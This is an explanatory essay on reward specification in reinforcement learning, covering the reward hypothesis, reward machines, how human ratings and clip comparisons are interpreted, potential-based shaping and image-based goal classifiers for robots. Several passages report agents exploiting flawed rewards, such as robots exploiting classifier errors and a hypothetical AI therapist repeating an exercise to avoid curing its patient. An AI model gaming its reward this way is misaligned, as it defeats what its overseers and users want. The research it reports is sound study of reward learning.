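Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis of 2004 holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what must be true of someone's preferences for this to hold. They start from preferences over histories, including gambles between histories, and from four classic axioms by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

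- Completeness: the person can rank any two options or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: for a good, a middling and a bad option, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.

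Together these guarantee that every history can be assigned a utility u such that the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. This already gives a reward for each step, equal to the change it makes in the utility of the history so far, but computing that reward may require the entire past.

A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·X for a first step t followed by a continuation X. In terms of utilities, the axiom is

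u(t·X) − u(t·Y) = γ(t) × (u(X) − u(Y))

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step. A shared first step may shrink the gap between two continuations, or erase it, but can never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when some Markov reward, with a discount that can vary from step to step, represents them. The proof also exists in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step.

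The fifth axiom gives a practical test that needs no algebra. The test is whether something earlier in a run could change which of two continuations is better. For the mug, ending on the left is better after a start on the left and worse after a start on the right, so a reward on the current state can't express this task. Bowling and colleagues trace Abel and colleagues' "use each action once" example to the same axiom.

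Some reasonable-sounding goals violate the original four axioms instead. Suppose a delivery robot should be as fast as possible while keeping its risk of a crash below 1%. Route X takes 10 minutes with a 1.5% risk, and route Y takes 20 minutes with no risk, so Y is better. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin before each trip and, on heads, takes route Z, which also takes 20 minutes with no risk. Mixing X with Z averages 15 minutes with a 0.75% risk, which is within the limit and faster than mixing Y with Z. This reverses the preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a more formal example of this kind, and another that violates continuity.

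Scoring whole trajectories wouldn't make the delivery task expressible, because any system that maximises the average score of its runs satisfies independence, however much of each run the score depends on.

Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting goals that people can't compare or can't measure on a common scale. This problem arises in reward learning when a person can't say which of two clips is better. Christiano and colleagues discarded such pairs, which let training continue but left the preferences incomplete.

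### Adding memory with a reward machine

When a task fails only the fifth axiom, state augmentation can fix the problem. Reward machines augment the state systematically. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) defines a reward machine as a small automaton that runs alongside the environment. It has a finite set of internal states, moves between them when certain events occur, and outputs a reward with each move. A separate labelling function detects the events.

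Consider an office robot that should fetch coffee only after someone asks for it. The request is spoken, so a moment later nothing in the room shows whether it happened. This machine is enough:

| Current machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked | Someone asks | Asked | 0 |
| Not asked | Robot picks up coffee | Finished | −1 |
| Asked | Robot picks up coffee | Asked | 0 |
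| Asked | Robot delivers coffee | Finished | +1 |

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged and gives a reward of 0. If someone asks for coffee and the robot then picks one up and delivers it, the rewards are 0, 0 and 1. If the robot picks up a coffee unasked, it receives −1 and the run ends. The pick-up looks the same in both runs, but the machine is in a different state. A reward that depends on both the room and the machine state is Markov again.

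Adding the machine enlarges the state space, because every state of the environment can occur with every state of the machine. If the robot can be in 100 places, with or without a coffee, the office has 200 states, and the two working machine states turn these into 400. That increase is small, but each separate fact the machine has to track multiplies the number of machine states. If each of ten colleagues may have not yet asked for coffee, asked for it or received it, the machine needs 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states and the combined total is about 11.8 million. Storing the last five office states in full, without selecting what matters, would give 200⁵, or 320 billion, combinations. A neural network doesn't need a table entry for each combination, but it still needs enough experience to learn which differences matter.

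If a person labels single images of the robot, the images must show the extra bit, for example with a light that turns on when someone asks. The robot's policy also needs the bit, because a robot that can't tell whether anyone has asked will fail even with a perfect reward.

Someone also has to know which events to record. Hyde and Santos try to avoid this requirement by learning the machine from past runs and their rewards. Their method looks for conflicts, where the same state, action and next state led to different rewards. In the coffee example, picking up a coffee gives a reward of 0 in one run and −1 in another. The method starts with two machine states and adds more until it can explain every conflict.

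### Temporal logic and other ways to state an objective

Linear temporal logic, which computer scientists also use to specify how programs should behave, describes such tasks with formulas. It adds operators for "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. With U for "until", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ◇ for "eventually", the coffee task could be

(¬pickup U ask) ∧ ◇deliver

The robot must not pick up a coffee until someone asks, and must eventually deliver one. The formula for this task is either true or false for a whole run. It is false both when nobody ever asks and the robot waits, and when the robot takes a coffee unasked. The reward machine distinguishes these runs by giving the first a reward of 0 and the second a reward of −1.

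Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first can express, in every finite environment, every ranking of policies that the second can. Four of the 17 bear most on the choice between judging moments and judging runs.

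| Type of objective | What the agent maximises | An objective it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of one-step rewards | Put the mug back where it was, after a delay |
| Reward machine | The same sum, with rewards that also depend on the machine state | Never touch the fire, with any repeated risk counting as total failure |
| Temporal logic formula | Probability that the formula is true | A strict ranking of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment |
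| Score for a whole trajectory | Expected score | At least a 50% chance of success, with no credit for more |

In the fire example, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of touching the fire at each step will eventually touch it over an infinite run, so "never touch the fire" has probability 0. If the chance is exactly zero, that probability jumps to 1. Discounted rewards can't reproduce the jump, because a tiny change in the policy can change their expected sum only slightly.

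A score for a whole trajectory can express anything that the other three types in the table can, which supports the common view that judging runs is more powerful than judging moments. But the 50% example shows that trajectory scores have limits too. If a successful run scores higher than a failed one, the agent gains by raising its chance of success from 60% to 90%, even though the person doesn't care about the difference. Subramani and colleagues also suspect that the most expressive of the 17 are impractical to optimise in general.

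Their comparison covers only policies that choose actions based on the current state alone. That matches common learning algorithms but leaves out agents with memory, the natural choice for history-dependent tasks. Many, but not all, of their results also hold for such agents.

### When the reward sees less than the state

The results so far assume that the reward can depend on the full state. A reward computed from a single camera image has a further limit, because many different states can produce the same image and must then all get the same reward. Alex Turner's example is an all-black picture. Using the last few images helps only if they show the difference between the states, and Turner thought his argument still held unless the number of images was extremely large.

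Turner also argued that it's impossible to tell what a reward on images encourages without knowing how the environment works. Rewarding blue pixels might lead an agent to look at blue objects, or to fill its own view with a blue screen. The two-button example is similar, though its world has no hidden information, because the same task needed opposite rewards in the two buildings.

His exception for graded trajectories covers cases like the mug, where an earlier image contains the missing fact. It doesn't cover a fake that looks real on camera from start to finish, because its recording is identical to a real one. Another sensor would help more than a longer clip. Bowling and colleagues allow for such a sensor by letting the designer compute the reward from observations the agent doesn't have.

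Turner disowned the post because reward changes a network during training but need not become its goal. The same point limits the theorems. They describe how a reward ranks policies, and Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside its effect on learning. An agent can fail to learn a task that its reward expresses perfectly, for example if it never happens to try the rewarded behaviour. It may also learn a task by luck from a reward that can't express it, as might happen if the backflip were trained with a reward on still images.

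## Studies of what people mean when they rate one moment

The theorems describe what a reward can express, but a designer who collects ratings also needs to know whether the ratings are rewards. A high rating for a mug one push away from its coaster could reflect the reward at that moment, the value of that state, or how good the robot's last move was.

### Three readings of the same rating

A smaller version of the mug task has three states, in which the mug is far from the coaster, near it or on it. At each step the robot can push the mug to the next state or wait. Having the mug on the coaster earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. The other two states earn 0. Pushes never fail, and γ = 0.9.

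Someone who is rating the robot's latest move may be reporting the advantage of that action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of state s under some policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows that policy afterwards. The advantage is therefore how much better the action is than what the policy would normally do. Under the best policy, the numbers are:

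| Mug | Reward | Value | Advantage of pushing | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.081 |
| Near | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.09 |
| On the coaster | 1 | 1 | – | – |

An action's advantage depends on the policy it is compared with. If the robot always waits when the mug is near, that state has a value of 0, and pushing has an advantage of 0.9. Once the robot has learned to push, the same push has an advantage of 0.

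Suppose people rate states by value and a program treats their ratings as rewards. When the mug is near the coaster, pushing it earns 0.9 for the current step and a discounted 0.9 × 1 for the next, a total of 1.8, and then the run ends. Waiting forever earns 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 9. The robot therefore keeps the mug beside the coaster and never finishes, even though every rating was accurate and the finished state was rated highest.

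This failure occurs only when the agent can't stay in the goal state. If the run continued with the mug on the coaster, the robot would receive a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and finishing would be worth 9.9.

### Ratings of single actions

Researchers have built methods that interpret human feedback as a reward, a value, or an advantage. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, sorts methods by whether they treat feedback as similar to a reward or to a value. *APPLE* (2021), which uses feedback to tune a robot's navigation system, lists advantage as another interpretation.

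In TAMER, a trainer scores an agent's actions live. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argue that an attentive trainer already considers an action's long-term effects when scoring it. TAMER therefore learns to predict the trainer's score for each action in each state, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted score. The agent doesn't add up future scores, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

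This avoids the mug robot's failure. When the mug is near, a trainer who scores actions by their expected return gives pushing 0.9 and waiting 0.81, so the agent pushes. An agent that added up the scores would prefer to wait, because each further wait would add another 0.81. But TAMER requires scores for actions. If people rate only states, the agent also has to predict which state each action leads to.

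*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people's scores depend on how the learner has been behaving. The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green squares. After each step, the worker set a slider from −50 (harshest punishment) to 50 (greatest reward).

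The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two runs, depending on the group, the dog walked through the green squares ("bad"), avoided them by a detour ("alright") or took the shortest permitted route ("good"). In the third run, every dog took the detour. All the workers therefore scored the same first step from the same square:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean score | Median score |
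|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

If people had been reporting a reward, or a value under the best policy, the three groups should have given similar scores. The positive scores after bad behaviour fit the advantage reading, because the detour improved on what that dog had done before. Under that reading, though, a dog that had taken the detour all along should have scored about 0 for taking it again, so the workers who rated that dog may have been comparing the detour with the shortest route.

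The workers had watched the earlier runs, and the researchers had told them how well trained the dog was. A judge who saw only the one step couldn't have taken either into account, so a score for a single time step can still depend on history.

MacGlashan and colleagues' method, COACH, treats the score as an advantage and makes the scored action more or less likely in proportion to it. This fits trainers' habit of giving less praise as the learner improves, since the advantage of an action shrinks to zero as the agent adopts it. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the scores equal the advantages under the current policy, but real trainers can only estimate that policy by watching the agent.

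*FRESH* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings of states and actions separately. A person watched recordings of an agent playing the Atari games Bowling and Skiing. They marked actions as good or bad for the state in which they occurred, and states as good or bad according to the rewards the agent could still get from there. The state labels were therefore closer to values than to rewards.

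Networks trained on these labels added bonuses to the game's own reward, 0.2 for taking the predicted best action and 0.1 for reaching a state predicted to be good. With both bonuses, the agent averaged 187 points in Bowling, 21.4% more than a human expert. It also outscored the expert with only the action labels, but did not score highly with only the state labels. This is some evidence that people's ratings of states are harder to use as rewards than their ratings of actions, but it comes from one game, and the bonus for states was half as large. The researchers also had to penalise the agent when the state barely changed, to stop it collecting bonuses without making progress.

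### Summed reward and regret in clip comparisons

Comparisons of clips are similarly ambiguous, because a clip shows both what the agent has achieved and where it is heading. The standard method assumes that only the summed reward within each clip affects people's choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people instead judge by regret, that is, by how far the behaviour in the clip departs from the best possible behaviour.

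Let S be the summed reward of a clip and V* the value of a state under the best policy. If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting,

regret = V*(start) − [S + V*(end)]

The bracket is the best total still possible after the behaviour in the clip, so regret is the return that the agent has lost. The summed-reward model puts S into the Bradley-Terry formula. The regret model uses minus the regret instead, which gives

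P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B)))

For example, suppose an agent is five steps from a goal, and every step has a reward of −1. In clip A it takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away. Both clips have a summed reward of −2, so the first model predicts a 50–50 split. The regret of A is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the regret of B is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The second model therefore predicts a 98% probability of choosing A, which is surely closer to how people would choose.

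If chance affects the outcome, the regret model adds up V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps, where Q* is the expected return of taking action a and then following the best policy. This sum excludes luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues tested both models with Mechanical Turk workers, who compared clips of a delivery van on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks had smaller effects. The workers first learned these amounts and practised driving, then each compared 40 to 50 pairs. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

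| Model | Average loss on held-out answers | Typical probability given to the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the average loss into a probability. The regret model fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. A separate test gives clearer evidence that people look ahead. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's prospects improved more (rank correlation of at least 0.3).

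The difference also affected training. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often than the other model, and with about 180 or more, both always did. The workers knew the exact rewards and had practised the task, so they were unusually well prepared to look ahead. People judging an unfamiliar robot may find it harder to recognise the best behaviour.

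### When the clip shrinks to one step

A one-step clip consists of a state, an action and the next state. When people choose between two such clips, the summed-reward model predicts that they compare the immediate rewards, while the regret model predicts that they compare the advantages, or how good a decision each action was in its own situation.

One push moves the mug from far to near, and another moves it from near onto the coaster. If each step earns the reward of the state it reaches, the summed-reward model predicts a preference for the second push. The regret model predicts a tie, because each push was the best action available. In a comparison between the first push and waiting while the mug is near, the summed-reward model predicts a tie and the regret model predicts a preference for the push.

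Under the summed-reward model, one-step clips also can't reveal the discount factor, since there are no later rewards to discount. Knox and colleagues point out that this leaves the learning problem underspecified, because the discount factor often determines which policy is best. The regret model doesn't have this problem, because advantages already take later rewards into account.

A still image contains no steps, so both models sum over zero steps and predict a tie for every pair of images. People can prefer one image to another, so they must be judging something else, such as the reward or value of the state.

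### Mistaking means for ends

The mug robot treated value entirely as reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that including even a small share of value in the reward can cause the same failure. The paper's example has a common state with a reward of 0, an intermediate state with a reward of −1 and a goal with a large reward M. An agent trying to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. From the intermediate state it can stay or move to the goal, which always leads back to the common state.

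The agent should maximise its average reward per step, which means going round the cycle as often as possible. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the numbers are:

| State | True reward | Value relative to the common state | Average steps per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 16.8 | 1 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 | 1 |

A full cycle takes 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step. If the values are used as rewards, the cycle earns 2.1 per step and staying in the intermediate state earns 16.8, so the agent stays there. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible average.

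Marklund and colleagues also consider a mixture, (1 − β) × reward + β × value. With the numbers above, the agent gets stuck once β exceeds about 0.13. With M = 200 and ε = 1/150, a β of 0.012 is enough. They prove that any fixed β above zero causes the failure if M is large enough and ε small enough.

They then show how ordinary reward learning can produce such a reward. They assume that people judge a clip by the rewards collected during it plus the value of its last state. When two one-step clips start in the same state, the reward of that state cancels out, so people's choices depend only on the values of the two end states. A program built on the assumption that people compare rewards will fit these choices by giving each state a reward equal to its value, plus some constant. With unlimited comparisons that link all the states, it recovers the value function exactly.

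One hypothetical example is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Getting a patient to resist a compulsion for one minute is a useful early step, so professional judges might prefer transcripts in which this happens. An AI rewarded for that step could keep repeating the one-minute exercise, because a cured patient would leave and provide no further reward.

### Rewarding the change in a rating

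An older example of the same failure involves a simulated bicycle. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles. Klassen (2016) gives a simpler version in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the standard solution. Every step gives a reward of −1, and a step towards the goal adds a bonus of 3. One step forwards and one step back then give 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can gain indefinitely by going back and forth. If each step back also subtracts 3, the round trip gives −2, just as it would with no bonus.

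The solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Let Φ(s), the potential, be any rating of states. Potential-based shaping keeps the task's own reward and adds

F = γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over T steps, the discounted sum of these additions is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

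This is a telescoping sum, in which every intermediate rating appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting term, Φ(s₀), doesn't depend on anything the agent does. The best policy is therefore unchanged if the agent's choices can't affect the final term either. There are three common cases:

- If a run never ends, γ is below 1 and the ratings are bounded, the final term shrinks to zero.
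- If runs can end and γ is below 1, the designer should set the potential to 0 wherever they end. Otherwise the agent could gain by ending the run sooner, later or in a different place.
- If there is no discounting, it is enough that every policy eventually reaches the same end state, because the final term is then the same for all of them.

The ratings must also depend only on the state, and the formula must use the same γ as the task. But the ratings don't have to be accurate, because a poor rating can slow learning down without changing which policy is best. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping produces the same learning updates as using the potentials as the learner's initial estimates of future reward. Ng and colleagues also prove that shaping must have this form to be safe in every environment.

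In the mug task, let the potential be the value of each state, with 0 after the run ends. When the mug is near, pushing adds 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 and waiting adds 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. These are the advantages in the first table. The robot no longer gains by waiting, because the rating doesn't rise.

However, shaping only works as an addition to a task reward. Without the reward of 1 for the finished mug, pushing adds 0 and the end of the run then adds −1, discounted to −0.9. Waiting forever also adds up to −0.09 / (1 − 0.9) = −0.9, so the robot gains nothing by finishing. A designer who has only ratings could leave the final potential at 1. Finishing would then be worth 0 and waiting −0.9, but the final rating would serve as the task reward, so it would have to be correct.

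Rewarding a robot for changes in the ratings of still images can't teach it to do a backflip. The robot ends a complete flip in the pose it started in, so the changes add up to zero, apart from the effect of discounting.

### How far clips avoid the ambiguity

Comparing complete runs solves the problem if actions have deterministic outcomes and both runs start in the same state. V*(start) is then equal for both runs, and V*(end) is 0 because no future remains for people to take into account. The regret model therefore makes the same predictions as the summed-reward model.

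Short clips from the middle of a run don't have this property. Marklund and colleagues note that with longer clips, the standard method learns a mixture of reward and value instead of value alone. As a rough estimate, if the k states in a clip came in random order, the fitted reward would spread the last state's value over all of them, so each state would get its own reward plus about 1/k of its value. For 15 states, that gives a β of about 0.06, which is below the 0.13 that traps the agent in the first version of their example but well above the 0.012 in the second. The states in real clips aren't in random order, so the true share of value could be quite different.

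Marklund and colleagues also cite evidence from an Atari game. In a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and others, an agent with a learned reward played Montezuma's Revenge. It climbed a ladder it had to use to complete the level, then stayed at the top. A video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which suggests that the reward model had learned the value of reaching the top.

Treating people's preferences as rewards is less harmful if they judge clips by regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) shows that, in this case, the standard method learns an approximation of the advantage under the best policy. If exact advantages are used as rewards, the best action in each state has a reward of 0 and every other action has a lower one, so the best policy is unchanged for any discount factor. This may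 explain why the summed-reward model has worked well in practice even though it describes people's preferences poorly.

The learned advantages can still be too high or too low by a constant, because comparisons of equally long clips don't determine the zero point. Suppose every step in the mug task gets an extra 0.12. Waiting forever is then worth 0.03 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.3, while pushing and finishing is worth 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.12 ≈ 0.23. A constant that is too low can make an agent end a run early. In small grid worlds, Knox and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by including clips that continue past the end of a run. An agent can also avoid it by choosing the action with the highest learned advantage, as TAMER does with its predicted scores.

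The designer can also try to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies ways to get people to follow whichever preference model the learning algorithm assumes. For single images, the wording of the question probably matters a lot. "How well is this going?" prompts people to report value, whereas "Is the mug on the coaster now?" is only about the current state.

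## Robots taught by labelling single images

Many robotics researchers ask people questions like "Is the mug on the coaster now?" and use the answers to train a goal classifier, a network that takes a camera image and outputs the probability that it shows a finished task. The robot then practises with that probability as its reward. Both the label and the reward apply to a single image, so these robots are a good practical test of which tasks a per-frame signal can specify.

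### From example images to a reward

The Stanford course slides *Learning Rewards* describe the basic method. A person collects images of successful and unsuccessful states and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The robot then runs reinforcement learning with the classifier's output as the reward.

Singh and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, use the logarithm of the probability:

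reward = ln p(success, given the image)

The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability, so an image with a probability of 0.9 gets a reward of −0.11, one with 0.1 gets −2.30 and one with 0.01 gets −4.61. The logarithm helps a robot that is still far from success, because raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.1, a gain of only 0.09, raises the reward by 2.3.

A classifier that is trained once and never updated tends to fail, because the robot learns to reach states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. Suppose the arm happens to be raised in every example of a mug on its coaster and lowered in every example of failure. The arm's position then separates the two sets as well as the mug's position does, so a robot that lifts its arm and ignores the mug may earn nearly the full reward. The classifier could have this flaw and still score 100% on new photographs taken in the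 same way. Reinforcement learning searches for whatever images score highest, including kinds that nobody thought to photograph.

One remedy is to keep retraining the classifier while the robot practises, using the states the robot visits as examples of failure. If the robot starts raising its arm for no reason, images of the raised arm soon fill the examples of failure, and the classifier stops rewarding it. Justin Fu and colleagues introduced one such method, VICE, in 2018.

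The obvious objection is that a robot that is learning will sometimes succeed, and the program will then label those successes as failures. This does less damage than it seems to. Suppose each training batch is half examples and half images from the robot. For a given kind of image, let e be its share of the examples and v its share of the robot's images. The best possible classifier outputs

p = e / (e + v)

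The mug is on the coaster in all the examples. If it is also there in 10% of the robot's images, the classifier gives such images a probability of 1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.91. This falls to 0.67 if the robot improves until half its images show success, and to 0.5 if all of them do. An image of a raised arm with the mug elsewhere never occurs among the examples, so its probability stays at 0 and success still gets the highest reward.

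According to Stanford's slides, balanced batches keep the output for successful states at 0.5 or above, but this seems slightly too strong. Suppose there are two coasters, each shown in half the examples, and the robot always uses the left one and reaches it immediately. The left coaster then has e = 0.5 and v = 1, so its output is 0.33, while the right coaster's output is 1. This gives the robot a reason to switch, even though it was already doing the task perfectly.

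### Asking about the most promising image

In Singh and colleagues' own method, VICE-RAQ, the program also shows a person, at regular intervals, the state that the classifier rates most likely to be a success and asks whether it is one. If it is, the image joins the positive examples, which partly corrects the mislabelling of real successes. If not, the person has caught the mistake that the robot was most likely to exploit. Asking about a randomly chosen image would usually reveal little, because most images from early practice are obvious failures.

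A real robot arm trained with VICE-RAQ learned from camera images to push an object into place, drape a cloth and put a book on a shelf. For each task, people supplied 80 images of success at the start and then answered 25, 50 or 75 queries, depending on the task, for a total of at most 155 labelled images. The robot practised for one to four hours and succeeded in all 10 test trials on each task.

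With only ten trials, a robot with a true success rate of 74% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. But three perfect scores in a row are hard to explain by luck, and they show that a few minutes of yes-or-no labelling can be enough for a real manipulation task.

The bookshelf task also shows why a classifier can specify more than a single goal image can. Another way to teach from images is to reward the robot for making its camera view similar to one picture of the finished scene. The shelf had several empty slots, and a book in any of them counted as success. A goal picture shows the book in only one slot, so a robot that put it in another free slot would lose reward even though it had succeeded. Eighty examples with the book in various slots let the classifier learn what they have in common.

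### Are labels cheaper than comparisons?

Singh and colleagues argue that asking people to compare trajectories, as Christiano and colleagues did, takes more human input and is harder for people than labelling outcomes. The figures fit the claim about input, since the backflip took about 900 comparisons and Singh and colleagues used at most 155 single images. Cody Wild, reviewing the work in the Alignment Newsletter in 2019, was impressed that labelling a successful end state is easier than demonstrating a series of actions.

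According to Stanford's slides, comparisons also usually take more human time. But the slides suggest that comparisons are easier, because comparing two attempts doesn't require anyone to produce an example of success. Someone had to obtain those 80 starting images, which is trivial for a book on a shelf because a person can put the book there by hand. It is much harder when only a skilled robot could reach the goal.

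The larger problem with Singh and colleagues' argument is the choice of tasks. An object in its place, a smooth cloth and a shelved book can all be recognised in one photograph. For such tasks, labels probably do take less human effort. The experiments can't show that the same would be true for a backflip, because no number of labels on still images would specify one. Effort can be compared fairly only on tasks that both kinds of feedback can teach, so the argument applies only to those tasks.

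### Drawing a curve over a whole video

In *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) used reward sketching to teach a robot to lift and stack blocks. People moved back and forth through each video and drew a curve of progress towards the goal, from 0 to 1. Values in a marked zone at the top meant that the task was complete at that time step. One person could annotate hundreds of frames per minute.

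People agreed well about which moments in a video were better, but they used the scale differently, so one person's 0.5 might be another's 0.7. The researchers therefore trained the reward model mainly on the order of frames within the same video. Two rules did most of the work:

- If the curve is more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, the model's score for the better frame should be at least 0.1 higher.
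- If the curve is above 0.85 (a success), the model's score should be at least 0.9. If the curve is below 0.85, the score should be at most 0.7.

Any shortfall adds to the loss, and shortfalls on the success rule count ten times as much. Suppose a person draws 0.3 when the gripper reaches for a block, 0.6 when it holds the block and 0.9 when the block is stacked. The model scores the same three moments 0.5, 0.55 and 0.8. Its first two scores differ by 0.05, which is 0.05 less than the required gap of 0.1, and its score for the stacked block is 0.1 too low. The loss is 0.05 + 10 × 0.1 = 1.05, so training mostly pushes up the score for the stacked block.

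The trained model then scored the laboratory's whole archive of robot videos, including those recorded for other tasks, and the robot learned from these scores without further practice. For stacking a green block on a red one, people sketched rewards for 1,201 attempts, about 3% of the roughly 41,000 in that part of the archive. The robot then lifted the green block in 80% of trials and stacked it in 60%, with 10 starting positions for each task. With green objects it had never seen, the rates were 50% and 40%. In a separate test with a cloth, it succeeded in 74% of 50 attempts.

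A curve of progress is closer to a value than to a reward, and confusing the two left the mug robot waiting beside its coaster. Cabi and colleagues' setup mostly avoids this problem. Each attempt ran for a fixed 20 seconds unless a safety rule ended it, so a robot that finished the task early kept receiving the highest score until time ran out.

Early reward models gave high scores to some behaviour that nobody wanted, and the robots exploited these errors, which the researchers call "delusions". People then sketched rewards for some of those attempts and the researchers retrained the model, usually two or three times per task. Singh and colleagues' queries correct the reward model in the same way, except that here a person has to notice the bad behaviour first.

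### What survives a reward model that reads one step

The person who draws the curve sees the entire attempt, but the reward network's input is only the camera images and joint-sensor readings from one time step. The network has no memory of earlier steps.

Suppose the gripper holds the green block just above the red one, puts it down badly, and picks it up again. The sensors may give the same readings before and after the mistake. Someone watching the video might draw 0.7 the first time and 0.4 the second, because the robot has just failed to place the block properly. If the readings are the same, the network has to give both moments the same score r, so the loss for this pair is r − r + 0.1 = 0.1 for every r. Training can't reduce this loss, so the person's knowledge of the earlier mistake has no effect on the reward.

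The learned reward can still capture any ordering that the person could have given from the time steps alone. Watching the whole video helps the person find the exact moment a grasp became secure, or work out what a blurred frame shows. This makes the labels more accurate without letting the reward depend on history.

Cabi and colleagues say that sketching suits tasks in which people can reliably compare two time steps, and that it would be hard to use where "variable speed is important" or for cycles, as in learning to walk. Cycles are a problem even before a network is involved, because a walking robot's tenth stride looks like its second. If the progress curve keeps climbing while the images repeat, the network has to give different scores to identical inputs, and if the curve stays flat, taking another step doesn't increase the reward.

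### Treating the last frame as the goal

Researchers can skip the labelling by assuming that a video ends in success. *Perceptual Values from Observation*, by Ashley Edwards and others, takes the last state of an expert's video as the goal and gives every other state a value based on how close it is to the end. The robot uses these estimated values to choose its actions. Cody Wild's summary in the Alignment Newsletter praised the idea as clear and easy to implement, but she worried that it "may have trouble with videos that don't match its goal-directed assumption."

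Single images do seem unable to specify some tasks, such as a backflip. The robot is standing in both the first and last frames, so if the last frame is the goal, a robot that never moves has already reached it. Stirring soup presents a similar problem, since the last frame of a video could come from almost any point in the stirring.

About 15% of the human demonstrations in Cabi and colleagues' archive ended without completing the task. A program that treated the last frame of every demonstration as a success would have learned from those failures too.

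Assuming that demonstrations end in success is still useful when the task has a visible end state and the demonstrations are mostly competent. In a 2023 experiment reported in Stanford's slides, Archit Sharma and colleagues trained a goal classifier using the final states of 50 demonstrations as examples of success. The robot that learned from this classifier succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 26% for one that directly imitated the same demonstrations.

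### Image classifiers on recent robots

Goal classifiers are still in regular use. The most impressive results come from Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. For most of their tasks, a person steered the robot through the job by hand and clicked a button when it was done, which gave about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure in roughly five minutes. The reward was 1 when the classifier detected success and 0 otherwise. A selection of their tasks shows the range:

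| Task | What the reward was based on | Classifier accuracy | Success after imitation | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | Two wrist cameras | 97% | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | Two side cameras | 96% | 2% | 100% |
| Passing an object between two arms | One side camera | 99% | 79% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | One wrist camera | 97% | 46% | 100% |
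| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | A person's label after each attempt | – | 8% | 100% |

The classifier was only one reason the robots succeeded. They also learned from 20 to 30 demonstrations, and on every task here except Jenga a person took over during practice to correct mistakes. But the reward came from single images in every row except the last, and it was good enough to train robots that didn't fail in testing.

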